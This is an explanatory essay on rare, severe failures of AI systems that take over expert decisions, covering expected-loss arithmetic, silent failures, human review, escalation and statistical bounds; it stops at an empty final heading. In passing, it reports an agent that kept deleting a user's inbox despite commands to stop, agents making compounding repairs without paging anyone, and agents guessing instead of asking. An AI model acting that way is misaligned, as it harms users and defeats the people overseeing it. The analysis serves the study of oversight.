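# Rare failures in AI systems that take over expert decisions in operations

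## Why rare failures can outweigh average accuracy

AI systems now make or propose many of the routine decisions that experts used to make in running a service, such as judging whether a server alert is real and what to do about it, clearing a chest X-ray as normal, renewing a prescription for blood-pressure tablets, or deciding when a taxi can pull out into traffic. Software can do each of these jobs with or without a person checking the result, and in some recent comparisons it was right more often than the experts.

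Average accuracy counts every wrong decision as one mistake, however much harm it does. An AI system that manages servers may restart the wrong one and keep users waiting for a minute, or it may wipe the only copy of their data. One that reads X-rays may send a healthy patient for an unnecessary scan or miss an early tumour. One that reviews prescriptions may query a harmless one or renew a drug that the patient's failing kidneys can no longer handle. A self-driving taxi may wait too long at a junction or hit someone crossing the road.

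A *rare failure* is a kind of wrong decision so infrequent that ordinary testing may never show it. A *severe failure* is a wrong decision that does far more harm than a typical error. The hard cases are failures that are both rare and severe, since some rare failures are trivial and some severe ones are so common that everybody plans for them.

Diagnosing server alerts is a good example of the expert work these systems take over. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an alarm at Kiro, Amazon's AI coding service, at 2:33 on a Sunday morning. An AI agent (a language model that can call software tools on its own) posted a diagnosis 13 minutes and 35 seconds later, and the on-call engineer read it and decided what to do. A week earlier, another alarm had looked like a capacity shortage across an entire model. The agent matched each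 error to its routing record and found that 96.5% of the errors came from two of the service's isolated cells. If it had stopped at the capacity explanation, it would have given the engineer a plausible but wrong diagnosis.

### Exposure, failure rate and expected loss

The *failure rate* is the probability of a failure per decision, mile or other stated unit of use. *Exposure* is the number of those units over which a failure could have occurred. *Severity* is the harm one failure does, and it is convenient to express it in money even where money is a poor measure.

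A count of failures means little unless we know how much the system was used. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) shows this with California road tests from 2017 to 2019. Waymo's cars dropped out of autonomous mode 224 times, or 0.083 times per thousand miles, while Zoox's dropped out only 58 times, but at a rate of 0.593 per thousand miles. Even a low failure rate can matter when a system makes many decisions. For *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow*, Stevens (2026) interviewed an executive at NeuBird AI, which sells an agent for handling outages, and reported that some of its customers were receiving millions of alerts a day when they signed up. If a million alerts a day each required a decision, a failure rate of one in 10,000 would produce a hundred failures a day.

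Expected loss puts the three quantities together. For each kind of failure, multiply exposure by rate by cost, then add up the kinds:

**Expected loss = Σ (exposure × failure rate × cost per failure)**

Pan and his co-authors use a shorter formula, the probability of a violation times its expected severity. This is enough to calculate the total expected loss, but separating the kinds of failure also shows which one is causing it.

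Suppose a company must choose between two agents, and each would handle 10,000 alerts a year. The figures are invented.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary errors, $200 each | 2% of cases: 200 a year, $40,000 | 4% of cases: 400 a year, $80,000 |
| Severe errors, $2 million each | 1 per 10,000 cases: $2,000,000 a year | 1 per 50,000 cases: $400,000 a year |
| Expected loss per year | $2,040,000 | $480,000 |
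| Average cost per error | about $10,100 | about $1,200 |

Agent A makes half as many mistakes as the other agent, but its expected loss is more than four times as large. Severe errors account for 98% of that loss, so eliminating all of its ordinary errors would reduce the loss by only 2%. Small changes in the cost of a severe error would not change the ranking, since A becomes the better choice only if that cost falls below $50,000.

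The company's accounts may well make the worse agent look cheaper. Agent A has a 37% chance of getting through a year without a severe error, and B has an 82% chance. In about three years out of ten, neither agent makes one. The accounts then show A costing $40,000 and B costing $80,000, so a manager who relied on them would wrongly choose A.

### Heavy tails and silent failures

Severity is *heavy-tailed* when a few events cause most of the harm. A standard model is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance of a loss larger than *s* is proportional to *s* raised to the power −α. A smaller α means a heavier tail. The largest 1% of events account for about 5% of the total loss when α is 3, and about two-thirds when α is 1.1. When α is 1 or below, the distribution has no finite average, so an organisation that averages its past losses will never get a stable figure to plan with.

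Claims about how heavy the tail is for AI agents rest mostly on judgement so far. Pan and colleagues say that heavy-tailed severity is common among agents, with most failures benign and some catastrophic, but they give no data on the distribution. They also note that no public repository yet records agents' failures in the field together with their exposure and operating context, which is roughly the data needed to estimate the distribution.

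Older automated software shows how large a single loss can be. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) describes how, in August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed a program with a configuration error that reactivated dormant code. The program placed orders without anyone approving them and lost $440 million in 45 minutes before staff stopped it, which almost exhausted the firm's capital. Srivastava and Sah divide this loss by an assumed maximum exposure and an assumed automation level, and conclude that the deployment had a 98% chance of failing. A single realised loss cannot support that probability, because the calculation requires an average loss.

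Knight's near-ruin also shows a limit of the expected-loss formula. The formula treats one loss of $440 million as equal to 440 losses of $1 million spread over decades, but a firm may survive the small losses and not the single large one. This matters for AI because many customers can run copies of the same model. A *common-cause failure*, one flaw that makes many copies of a system fail in the same way, may leave the expected loss unchanged but cause all of it to occur in one afternoon.

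Other failures are harder to notice than a taxi hitting a wall. A *silent failure* is a wrong decision that looks like a success until something exposes it, which may never happen. When an AI system wrongly clears a chest X-ray, for example, the patient goes home and the hospital's records show a normal film, correctly read. Pan and colleagues give the example of a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. The language model presents it as current, the technician follows it, and no single component appears to have broken. They also cite a report that Deloitte Australia prepared for the government, which contained references to works that do not exist and an invented quotation from a court.

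Silent failures make the recorded failure rate too low. Suppose that only one in five of agent A's severe errors is detected, while all of B's are. A's recorded severe rate is then one per 50,000, the same as B's, and its recorded loss is $440,000 a year against B's $480,000. A is more dangerous but looks cheaper, and a longer record would not correct this because the undetected errors would still be missing from it.

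### What a diagnostic score leaves out

Medicine offers the clearest recent evidence that AI can beat experts on average. Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, has a language model play a panel of doctors who propose diagnoses, choose tests and challenge one another. The journal *Science* published a comparison of the system with generalist physicians in October 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*, the system was right in 83.2% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while the physicians, who could consult reference works, were right in 36.1%. On 325 emergency-department cases, the system scored 80.3% and the physicians 46.8%. A separate study, described in Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026), found that an OpenAI reasoning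 model matched and often outperformed doctors on tasks that included real emergency cases.

These margins are large and should be taken seriously, but they measure how often the diagnosis was right. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, an earlier preprint by Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), describes the method behind MAI-DxO's scores. The system starts with two or three sentences about a patient and asks for further findings. A second model, the gatekeeper, holds the case file and releases a finding only when the system specifically requests it. Once the system commits to a diagnosis, a third model grades it from 1 to 5. A 4 means that the core disease is right and treatment would hardly change. A 3 means that the general category is right but the diagnosis contains a major error, for instance about the cause. A 1 means that the diagnosis has no meaningful overlap with the truth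 and that following it "would likely lead to harmful care".

Headline accuracy in the preprint is the share of cases graded 4 or 5. A nearly correct diagnosis and a dangerously wrong one therefore lower it by the same amount, and two systems with the same accuracy could do very different amounts of harm. Even a grade of 1 only roughly indicates severity, since the harm depends on what treatment follows and how soon somebody notices the error. The emergency comparison has the same gap. Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* points out that the comparison's protocol scores the diagnosis but not the safety of treatment or what later happened to the patient.

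The choice of patients also matters. None of the journal cases in the preprint involved a healthy person or a benign complaint, so Nori and colleagues could not measure false alarms. Clearing chest X-rays is nearly the opposite task, because most of the people who come for one may have nothing wrong and the danger lies in missing the few who do. The emergency cases were closer to everyday practice, but they covered only patients whom the hospital later admitted, with an identifiable complaint and a final diagnosis. They also excluded patients who went straight to intensive care.

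The two sets in the *Science* study contain 629 cases, so a failure that occurs once in 10,000 cases has about a 6% chance of appearing in them. The reference diagnoses also contain errors. Libnanews reports that clinicians who reviewed 71 of the emergency records corrected 13 of them. If the unreviewed records contain mistakes at a similar rate, those mistakes would far outnumber failures that occur once in 10,000 cases.

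This does not mean that MAI-DxO's errors are worse than a doctor's. On the emergency cases, the physicians made about 2.7 times as many errors, so the system's average error would have to do more than 2.7 times as much harm as theirs for the system to do more harm overall. That is unlikely if its errors are all mild, but could happen more easily if a few are very severe. Agent A's average error is more than eight times as severe as B's, and a single severe failure among about two hundred errors is enough to produce that ratio. Microsoft has announced a study at a Boston hospital in which patients will interact with the system directly.

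### Four ways to divide the work

A wrong decision does harm only if it takes effect. Srivastava and Sah build this into their version of expected loss, which multiplies the probability of a failure, the probability that the failure leads to harm at a given level of automation, and the severity of the harm. Under their assumptions the middle term equals the chance that somebody or something carries out the faulty decision. Where a person reviews the decisions, that chance is one minus the *catch rate*, the share of the AI system's wrong decisions that a reviewer detects and stops in time:

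**Expected loss = Σ (exposure × failure rate × (1 − catch rate) × cost per failure)**

A reviewer would have to catch about 78% of agent A's severe errors to reduce A's expected loss to that of agent B without review. This calculation excludes the reviewer's pay and any ordinary errors the reviewer catches. The catch rate should be estimated separately for each kind of failure, because a reviewer who catches 90% of ordinary errors may catch a much smaller share of errors that look like successes.

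Organisations divide the work between person and machine in four main ways.

| Arrangement | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Approves each decision before it takes effect | A doctor signs every renewal the AI drafts |
| Watching | Follows the system at work and can intervene | A safety driver sits at the wheel of the taxi |
| Escalation | Decides only the cases the AI passes on | The AI clears plainly normal X-rays and sends the rest to a radiologist |
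| No individual review | Sees results afterwards, if at all | The AI restarts a server and reports what it did |

An AI system is a *supervised assistant* if a person approves its decisions or watches it work. It is an *autonomous system* if its decisions take effect without a person reviewing each one. Escalation falls in between, because a person reviews only the cases the AI passes on.

Microsoft sells an agent that investigates and repairs faults in its Azure cloud, and Microsoft's *Run modes* describes two settings for it. In Review mode, the agent proposes a repair, such as restarting a slow application, and an administrator approves or denies it. In Autonomous mode, the agent makes the repair and reports afterwards. Review mode covers only operations on Azure infrastructure, so the agent can still send an email without approval. The documentation recommends Review mode for live production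 incidents but lists Autonomous mode as the default for incident response plans.

Microsoft advises customers to start in Review mode, observe the agent's proposals for two to four weeks, and then switch to Autonomous mode for the kinds of action they consistently approve. This is a sensible way to find common errors, but it is very unlikely to reveal rare ones. At 10,000 alerts a year, agent A would handle about 770 in four weeks and have roughly a 7% chance of making a severe error in that time.

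Human monitoring works only if the system acts slowly enough for a person to intervene. A safety driver may have a second or two to brake. In the interview Stevens reported, NeuBird's executive said the company's agent can build and roll out a security patch in milliseconds to seconds, subject to the customer's own approvals and gates. Nobody can review and stop a rollout that fast once it has started, so any check has to come beforehand, or the system must be able to undo the change.

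In *escalation*, the AI system itself chooses to pass a case to a human expert instead of deciding it. Its value depends on whether the system can identify the cases it is likely to get wrong. ResolveAI offers an on-call agent that closes the alerts it can and passes the rest to engineers. According to the company in Business News This Week's *ResolveAI Launches SRE-1 Production AI Model*, a single investigation by its new model succeeds on 38.8% of hard incidents, so a large part of the job is identifying when to hand over. Pan and colleagues argue that an agent that escalates because its reasoning is incomplete has behaved reliably, even though a plain success rate would count the task as unfinished.

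Escalation takes expert time, but it can cost little compared with rare, severe errors. If agent A escalated 500 of its 10,000 alerts at $300 each, this would cost $150,000. Assuming the engineers decided those cases correctly, escalation would pay for itself if the 500 included at least 7.5% of the severe errors A would otherwise have made. Silent failures are a problem here too, because an agent with no sign that anything is wrong has no reason to escalate.

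The five main views on how to handle rare and severe failures are: keep an expert in review, base decisions on the measured failure rate, treat operating experience alone as too little proof, search for failures and forecast their frequency, or limit the damage a wrong decision can do. Their supporters disagree on three questions of fact: whether human supervisors catch rare errors, how systems have performed without a reviewer so far, and whether more capable models fail less severely.

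## The case for keeping an expert in review

An expert reviewer is worth having if they stop some of an AI system's wrong decisions before they do harm, even if they are no better than the system at making those decisions. For this reason, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, Princeton University, 2026) recommends that the reliability we require of an agent should rise with its autonomy. A programmer reads a coding assistant's suggestions before using them, so a bad suggestion is usually just an annoyance. A customer-service chatbot's answers reach customers without an expert checking them first. Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. He bought a full-fare ticket, the airline refused the refund, and a tribunal ordered it to pay damages. In the Princeton group's view, an agent that succeeds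 on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system.

### What a reviewer is worth

Let *p* be the AI's failure rate and *c* the reviewer's catch rate. Without exposure and cost, the previous section's formula for expected loss under review becomes:

**Rate of failures that take effect = p × (1 − c)**

Suppose the AI fails in 1 of every 1,000 cases and handles 10,000 cases. Without review, about ten failures take effect. Even a reviewer who catches only half of them reduces that to about five. A reviewer who catches 90% reduces it to about one, the same result as making the AI ten times more reliable.

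Review can also catch failures that nobody predicted, an advantage the formula leaves out. Developers can fix only the failures they have discovered, but a radiologist may notice a kind of tumour that nobody thought to test the AI on. Each time an engineer rejects a bad repair, the company also learns something about *p* that it might otherwise have learned from an outage. The company can always relax review later, but it may never recover a wiped database.

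The main argument against reviewing everything is the cost. Agent A from the previous section makes one $2 million error per 10,000 alerts, so a reviewer who catches 90% of such errors saves an average of $180 per alert. For agent B, the saving is $36. If reviewing an alert takes $100 of an engineer's time, review is worth the cost for A but not for B. This suggests that an AI's rare failures are under control, and review can stop, once review costs more than the harm it prevents. A company that does not know how often its AI fails severely cannot apply this test, and supporters of review would say it should keep its reviewers until it can.

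Reviewers also make mistakes. If an expert wrongly overturns 1 in 1,000 of the AI's correct decisions, this adds about ten errors in 10,000 cases, as many as the AI made. Review can still be worthwhile if the expert's mistakes are less harmful than the AI's, such as an unnecessary scan rather than a missed tumour.

### Why the AI's own mistakes must set the catch rate

A hospital that estimates *c* from how often its radiologists are right in general would probably overestimate it, because a faint tumour that the AI misses may also be hard for a person to see. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 cases are hard, and that a reviewer would catch 99% of errors on easy cases and 60% on hard ones. The reviewer's average over all cases is 95%. But if nine of the AI's ten errors fall on hard cases, the reviewer catches only 64% of them, and 3.6 failures get through instead of the 0.5 that the average would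 predict. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2002), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, focused on this problem when they modelled how a person and a computer search X-ray films for cancer together.

Breast screening gives some idea of how much an AI's misses can overlap with an expert's. In *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, an AI would have ruled out 223 cases that were cancer. Radiologists who read the same cases in ordinary practice recalled 141 of them (63%). The 82 they missed were more than half of the 148 cancers they missed in total. These radiologists were not checking the AI's verdicts, though, and one who had just seen a verdict of "no cancer" might catch fewer.

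*Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* compared AI services with radiologists who could see the AI's results when checking scans for bleeding inside the skull. On the same set of scans, the AI services missed 45 bleeds and the radiologists missed 12, so the radiologists must have caught at least 33 of the AI's misses, or 73%. The AI also raised 293 false alarms, while the radiologists raised only four, so they rejected at least 98% of the AI's. False alarms were probably easier to correct because they show the reviewer where to look, while a missed bleed could be anywhere in the scan.

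A second AI would be a cheaper reviewer than a doctor, but it may have the same blind spots as the first. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that when one model writes code and another from the same family reviews it, the pair may miss nearly as many faults as either would alone. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) measured this overlap on 999 images in a study of fake legal evidence. AI models tended to get the same images right or wrong (correlations of 0.66 to 0.84), but their results were only weakly correlated with people's (0.26 to 0.34).

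These correlations greatly affect the share of the AI's mistakes that a reviewer catches. If two judges each have an error rate *e* and their errors have correlation *r*, both are wrong on the same image with probability *e*² + *r* × *e* × (1 − *e*). If the error rate is 10%, a reviewer whose errors are independent of the AI's catches 90% of its mistakes. With a correlation of 0.3, roughly that between a person and a model, the reviewer catches 63%. With a correlation of 0.75, typical of two models, the reviewer catches about 23%. Spotting fake images is a different job from reading scans or diagnosing outages, so the exact figures will not carry over. But an expert who is no more accurate than the AI could still be a much better reviewer than another AI.

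### Do experts know the rare cases better?

Supporters of review have often made a stronger claim, that experts are better than AI at rare cases especially. A radiologist can learn to recognise a disease from a few examples, while a conventional learning algorithm needs many, and rare diseases together affect a large share of patients. *Comparative Advantage of Humans versus AI in the Long Tail* (Agarwal, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested the claim on chest X-rays. It used readings by 227 radiologists, who each assessed between 30 and 120 cases without AI help, from a set of 324 at Stanford's hospital. For each case, they judged how likely each of 79 diseases was.

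Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with two algorithms. CheXpert was trained to recognise 12 diseases from 224,316 labelled X-rays. CheXzero was trained on more than 377,000 X-rays and their written reports, so it could score any disease that a user described in words. The comparison used *concordance*, on which guessing scores 0.5. If a panel of chest specialists thought one patient more likely than another to have a disease, concordance is the chance that the radiologist or algorithm ranked the two patients the same way.

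The radiologists scored 0.58 across all 79 diseases, and CheXzero scored 0.67. CheXpert scored 0.72 on its 12 diseases but did much worse on the rarest of them. When Agarwal and colleagues gave CheXpert 0.5 for each disease it could not assess, its average fell below 0.54. CheXzero beat the radiologists on both rare and common diseases. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that the experts' advantage on rare diseases had disappeared, at least for predictions from chest X-rays.

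That conclusion is weaker than it sounds. For 45 of the 79 diseases, the sample contained no patient whom the panel thought more likely than not to have the disease. For those diseases, the study compared rankings of people who were probably free of the disease, so it could not show who would catch a real case. Using a ranking to make decisions also requires choosing a score at which to act, which is hard when there are few examples to learn from. Some of the conclusions changed when Agarwal and colleagues used a different measure.

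Both algorithms are now several years old. Later general-purpose systems have strengthened the case against the experts, since Microsoft's MAI-DxO beat physicians by a wide margin on difficult journal cases. But researchers are still working on how to detect rare findings on X-rays. *Overview of the CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (2026) presents a public benchmark for this task. *Handling Supervision Scarcity in Chest X-ray Classification* (2026), an entry to the challenge, explains that models train on 30 kinds of finding and must also recognise six others without labelled examples.

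Experts can be right about unusual patients when an AI is wrong. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* tested an AI on children with a rare brittle-bone disease. At least five radiologists contradicted the AI in 86 instances and were right in 76. A single reviewer would not have a majority like this to rely on.

The case for review holds even if experts are no better than the AI at rare cases, as long as they make different errors. *A Systematic Review*, which covers AI for finding lung nodules on chest X-rays, describes a study in which radiologists missed 91 nodules that the AI found, while the AI missed 68 that the radiologists found. The radiologists were the weaker readers by that count, but they would still have corrected 68 of the AI's mistakes.

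### Escalation as a cheaper form of review

An expert who reviews every case spends most of the time confirming correct decisions. Escalation avoids much of that work, and the simplest way to arrange it is a confidence threshold: the system gives each of its answers a confidence score, decides the cases that score above the threshold and escalates the rest. *GLiDE* (2026), a paper on a fast decision model, sets out the two quantities to watch:

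**Coverage = cases the AI decides ÷ all cases**

**Selective risk = wrong decisions among those cases ÷ cases the AI decides**

Raising the threshold lowers coverage and usually lowers the risk. The invented figures below are for an agent that would get 200 of 10,000 alerts wrong if it decided all of them.

| Coverage | Alerts escalated | Errors left | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 200 | 2.0% |
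| 95% | 500 | 120 | 1.3% |
| 80% | 2,000 | 40 | 0.5% |
| 50% | 5,000 | 10 | 0.2% |

At 80% coverage, the agent escalates 160 of the 200 alerts it would get wrong. If the engineers get 95% of those right, they stop 76% of the errors. A reviewer who catches 76% of errors would stop as many, but the engineers read only a fifth of the alerts. Escalating the next 3,000 alerts removes only 30 more errors.

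*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares real systems with an ideal one whose confidence ranks every correct answer above every wrong one. An ideal version of this agent would escalate only the 200 alerts it would get wrong and decide the other 98% correctly. Real systems fall short partly because some cases are truly ambiguous and conditions change after testing. For rare failures, the most worrying cause is bad ranking, where the system is more confident in some of its wrong answers than in many of its right ones. Bad ranking accounts for the ten errors left at 50% coverage, and if one of them wipes a database, the engineers will not have seen that alert despite reading 5,000 others.

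*Calibration* adjusts confidence scores to match how often the system is right, but it does little to fix this. If an agent reports 99% confidence but is right 90% of the time, calibration lowers the number to 90%. Rabanser and Papernot show that the usual methods hardly change the order of the scores, so the expert still sees almost the same cases. The Princeton group imagines a code-reviewing agent that is about 70% confident in everything. Even if it is right 70% of the time, the expert can't use its confidence to decide which answers to check.

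Calibration matters for choosing the threshold for escalating to an expert. Escalating is worthwhile when the chance of an error times its cost exceeds the cost of the expert's time. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) derives such a rule for a weaker model that can pass tasks to a stronger one, and shows that how well the rule works depends on calibration. If having an engineer decide costs $300 and a severe error costs $2 million, the agent should escalate unless it is at least 99.985% sure of avoiding one. Checking that an agent's confidence is that accurate would take tens of thousands of cases.

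Agents have been poor at knowing when to ask. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, took programming and database tasks and removed or muddled some of the information needed. They gave four models a tool for asking a simulated human. The models solved 75% to 89% of the tasks with all the information, but only 4% to 24% when they had to find the gaps and ask about them. On the database tasks, one model asked a useful question about only 14% of the gaps. Agents often filled the gaps with plausible guesses, which is how a silent failure starts. A smaller model solved more tasks after Trinh and colleagues trained it to ask better questions, so this weakness may be fixable.

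More recent models have a related problem. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gave ten models short scenarios such as tidying a folder, where moving a file to the bin is easy to undo but deleting it permanently is not. Every model asked the user less often when it had to do the job with tools than when it judged a proposed action. One model's rate of asking fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. The two settings differed in several ways, so the cause is unclear. But when a written policy settled whether to ask, the three models tested chose correctly at least 97% of the time. A company would therefore do better to write down which actions always need approval than to rely on the agent to decide when to ask.

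Frequent questions from one agent can also delay more urgent questions from others. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models a person who is only sometimes available and can answer one question at a time. In this model, whether an agent should ask depends partly on what the other agents need.

### When an agent answers the alerts

In *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, Boris Tane (2026) proposes that AI agents handle server alerts and page an engineer only when they are stuck. Tane, who is building a company on the idea, argued in August that firms set their alert thresholds high to avoid waking engineers, and so miss early signs of trouble. Because agents can handle far more alerts than engineers can, Tane suggests that a firm could run thousands of checks and have agents respond to all of them. The agents would close false alarms with their reasoning attached, fix what they could, and assemble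 the evidence before paging an engineer.

Engineers would get more sleep under this plan, and agents might catch some problems much earlier. But as agents handled more alerts, the number of failures would grow unless the failure rate fell to match. Alarms that the agent closes by mistake are especially worrying because nobody may look at them again.

Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software failures, replied the next day in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026). He expects agents to fix many incidents, but fears that in a really complex one the agent will not page anybody. It will try a repair that makes things worse, and then try another. By the time engineers get involved, they will have to understand both the original fault and everything the agent has done since, and they may have to fight an agent that is still making changes. He says that unexpected behaviour by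 complex control systems contributed to the Air France 447 and Boeing 737 MAX disasters. He expects agents to be even harder to predict, because they pursue their goals in ways a human colleague would not.

This objection shows a limit of the *p* × (1 − *c*) model, which treats a failure as a single wrong decision that does a fixed amount of damage. Suppose that after each failed repair an agent has a one in ten chance of recognising that it is stuck. It will make ten failed repairs on average before it pages anyone, and each may add to the damage. An engineer who would have rejected the first repair in review may be unable to fix the system after the tenth. Stopping the agent can also be difficult. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) cites an OpenClaw agent that began deleting a user's Gmail inbox and continued despite repeated commands to stop.

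Tane's post contains a partial answer to Hochstein's objection. He suggests starting with one noisy alert, giving the agent read-only access, and comparing its conclusions with the engineers' for two weeks. When the agent later proposes a repair as a code change, an engineer approves or rejects it. An agent limited in this way cannot make an incident worse by making repeated repairs. But Tane also wants agents to carry out some fixes automatically, and the objection still fully applies to those.

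Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes an arrangement close to the cautious version. Claude, Anthropic's AI, responds first when the company's systems for building and testing software fail, and posts an analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens. The fix is most often a code change that the on-call engineer reviews, merges and deploys. Written rules help decide when to page someone, for example when the error rate stays above 2% for more than five minutes, so paging does not depend entirely on Claude recognising that it is stuck. A separate agent, however, has permission to turn new features up or down by itself. The article promotes Anthropic's product, and it does not report how often Claude's diagnoses were wrong or how many of those errors engineers caught.

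Requiring approval for every fix would prevent the runaway repairs that Hochstein fears, but safety would then depend on a tired engineer finding the flaw in a well-argued proposal. The engineer may also be out of practice, which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge warned in 1983 can happen to people who supervise automated systems.

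## The case for letting the measured failure rate decide

An engineer who approves repairs all night will sometimes approve a bad one, so a reviewer's signature doesn't guarantee safety. Supporters of the measured failure rate would judge people and machines by the same measure, the number of serious failures divided by the number of cases. They would let an AI system work alone once its *operating record*, meaning how much it has been used in real operations and the failures observed there, shows a lower rate of serious failures than the experts it would replace.

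### The cost of waiting

If an AI fails less often than the experts, every case they keep handling carries an avoidable risk:

**Harm from waiting = exposure during the wait × (experts' failure rate − AI's failure rate) × harm per failure**

In 2024, 39,345 people died on US roads, about 108 a day, according to *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, a paper by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo. If self-driving cars could take over a tenth of US driving at half the current death rate, each year of delay would mean about 2,000 more deaths.

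RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes a model of this trade-off by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves. In one scenario, self-driving cars go on sale in 2020 when they are 10% safer than the average driver, become about 90% safer by 2035, and save 1.1 million American lives by 2070. If regulators hold them back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect, they save 580,000. Early introduction saved more lives in the long run in all 500 scenarios. These results depend on the assumption that cars improve faster when they drive more. Kalra also warned that a backlash after one bad crash could halt the industry and lead to the most deaths. RAND disclosed that her spouse was president of a self-driving vehicle company at the time.

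Some doctors now make the same argument from real data. In an interview carried by New Hampshire Public Radio (2025), the neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin compared US road deaths to losing a full plane every day. He and the cardiologist Eric Topol later organised an open letter urging governments to clear the way for self-driving cars. Axios' *Doctors rally behind autonomous vehicles as public health issue* (2026) notes that the letter relies on a study by Waymo employees, though Slotkin says neither he nor Topol has a financial interest in any self-driving car company.

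Slotkin has also compared the case to a medical trial that researchers stop early because the treatment works too well to withhold. In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, the security expert Schneier quotes the passage but thinks Slotkin's essay sounds as if Waymo had paid for it. The comparison is imperfect because trials usually assign patients at random and fix the rules for stopping in advance, while a robotaxi company chooses where and when its cars drive.

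The moral argument is strongest when the AI's advantage is large and well measured. It also counts against demanding too much proof, because waiting for certainty causes harm if the AI is better. But if the AI turns out to be worse than the experts, the same subtraction gives the harm from going ahead.

### Rates that outsiders can check

Outsiders may have no way to judge how much weight to give a company's claim that it tested its agent thoroughly or that a doctor oversees its prescriptions. They can recalculate a failure rate if they have data on the failures and the exposure. A record from real use also includes situations that the designers never thought to test. Scanlon and his co-authors at Waymo call performance on the road the "gold standard" for this reason.

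The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, has carried out such a check on Waymo. It combined the crash reports that companies must file with the US government with the mileage that Waymo publishes, and found a crash rate 68% below that of human drivers (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). It could not do the same for Waymo's competitors, which report crashes but not driverless miles.

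A vendor can also pool records from copies of the same AI version, so one with many customers may collect more cases in a week than an engineer sees in a career. That may be enough to measure the AI's rate of severe failures, even when nobody could ever measure an individual expert's. Pooling only works if the copies are the same and do similar work.

### What a clean record proves

An AI that has handled *n* cases without a severe failure may still have a failure rate above zero, because even a dangerous system can avoid failure for a while by chance. The useful figure is the *upper bound*, the highest failure rate still compatible with the record at a stated confidence level, usually 95%.

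If the failure rate is *p*, the chance of getting through one case is 1 − *p*, and the chance of getting through *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05**

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*. This leaves the *rule of three*:

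**Upper bound ≈ 3 ÷ n**

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule of three to surgeons reporting series of operations without a death. A surgeon with 100 such operations can rule out a death rate above about 3%, which is far from showing that the operation is safe. The rule works well for more than about 30 cases.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, explain that the 95% means a clean record would have at most a 5% chance of occurring if the true rate were above the bound. It does not mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of being below the bound, because that probability would depend on what we believed before the trial. The calculation assumes that the system and its conditions stay the same and that one case does not affect another.

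A short trial with no severe errors is weak evidence that such errors are rare. Microsoft suggests a four-week trial, in which the company in the earlier example would handle about 770 alerts. If it saw no severe errors, the upper bound on the severe error rate would be about 1 in 260. An agent with a true rate of 1 in 1,000, ten times agent A's, would complete such a trial without a severe error nearly half the time.

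### Allowing for some failures

A rule that required a perfect record would reject many good systems, since anything used enough will eventually fail. When failures are rare and independent, their number follows the Poisson distribution. If *m* is the expected number of failures, the chance of seeing exactly *k* is:

**P(k) = e⁻ᵐ × mᵏ ÷ k!**

The upper bound after *k* failures is *m*/*n*, where *m* is the value at which the chance of seeing *k* or fewer failures is 5%. With no failures, e⁻ᵐ = 0.05 and *m* is 3.00, which gives the rule of three. With one failure, e⁻ᵐ × (1 + *m*) = 0.05 and *m* is 4.74. With two, e⁻ᵐ × (1 + *m* + *m*²/2) = 0.05 and *m* is 6.30.

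| Failures seen in n cases | Observed rate | 95% upper bound | Bound ÷ observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.00/n | – |
| 1 | 1/n | 4.74/n | 4.7 |
| 2 | 2/n | 6.30/n | 3.1 |
| 5 | 5/n | 10.5/n | 2.1 |
| 10 | 10/n | 17.0/n | 1.7 |
| 100 | 100/n | 118/n | 1.2 |

The last column shows how slowly the uncertainty shrinks. After two failures, the true rate could still be three times the observed rate. The upper bound comes within 20% of the observed rate only after about a hundred failures.

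The same company can use these bounds to decide when to stop reviewing. At the earlier figures of $100 per review, $2 million per severe error and a 90% catch rate, review stops paying for itself when the severe failure rate falls below 1 in 18,000. To show that with 95% confidence, an agent must handle 54,000 alerts without a severe error, which is more than five years of work at this company. Agent A has less than a 1% chance of doing so, and agent B has only a 34% chance, even though its true rate of 1 in 50,000 is well below that threshold.

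The company could extend the trial to about 113,000 alerts and allow two severe errors. This would raise B's chance of passing to 60% without relaxing the standard of proof, but the trial would last 11 years. The company must also set the trial's length and the number of errors allowed in advance, because checking the record every month and stopping at the first favourable result would give a bad agent many chances to pass by luck.

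### RAND's calculation for self-driving cars

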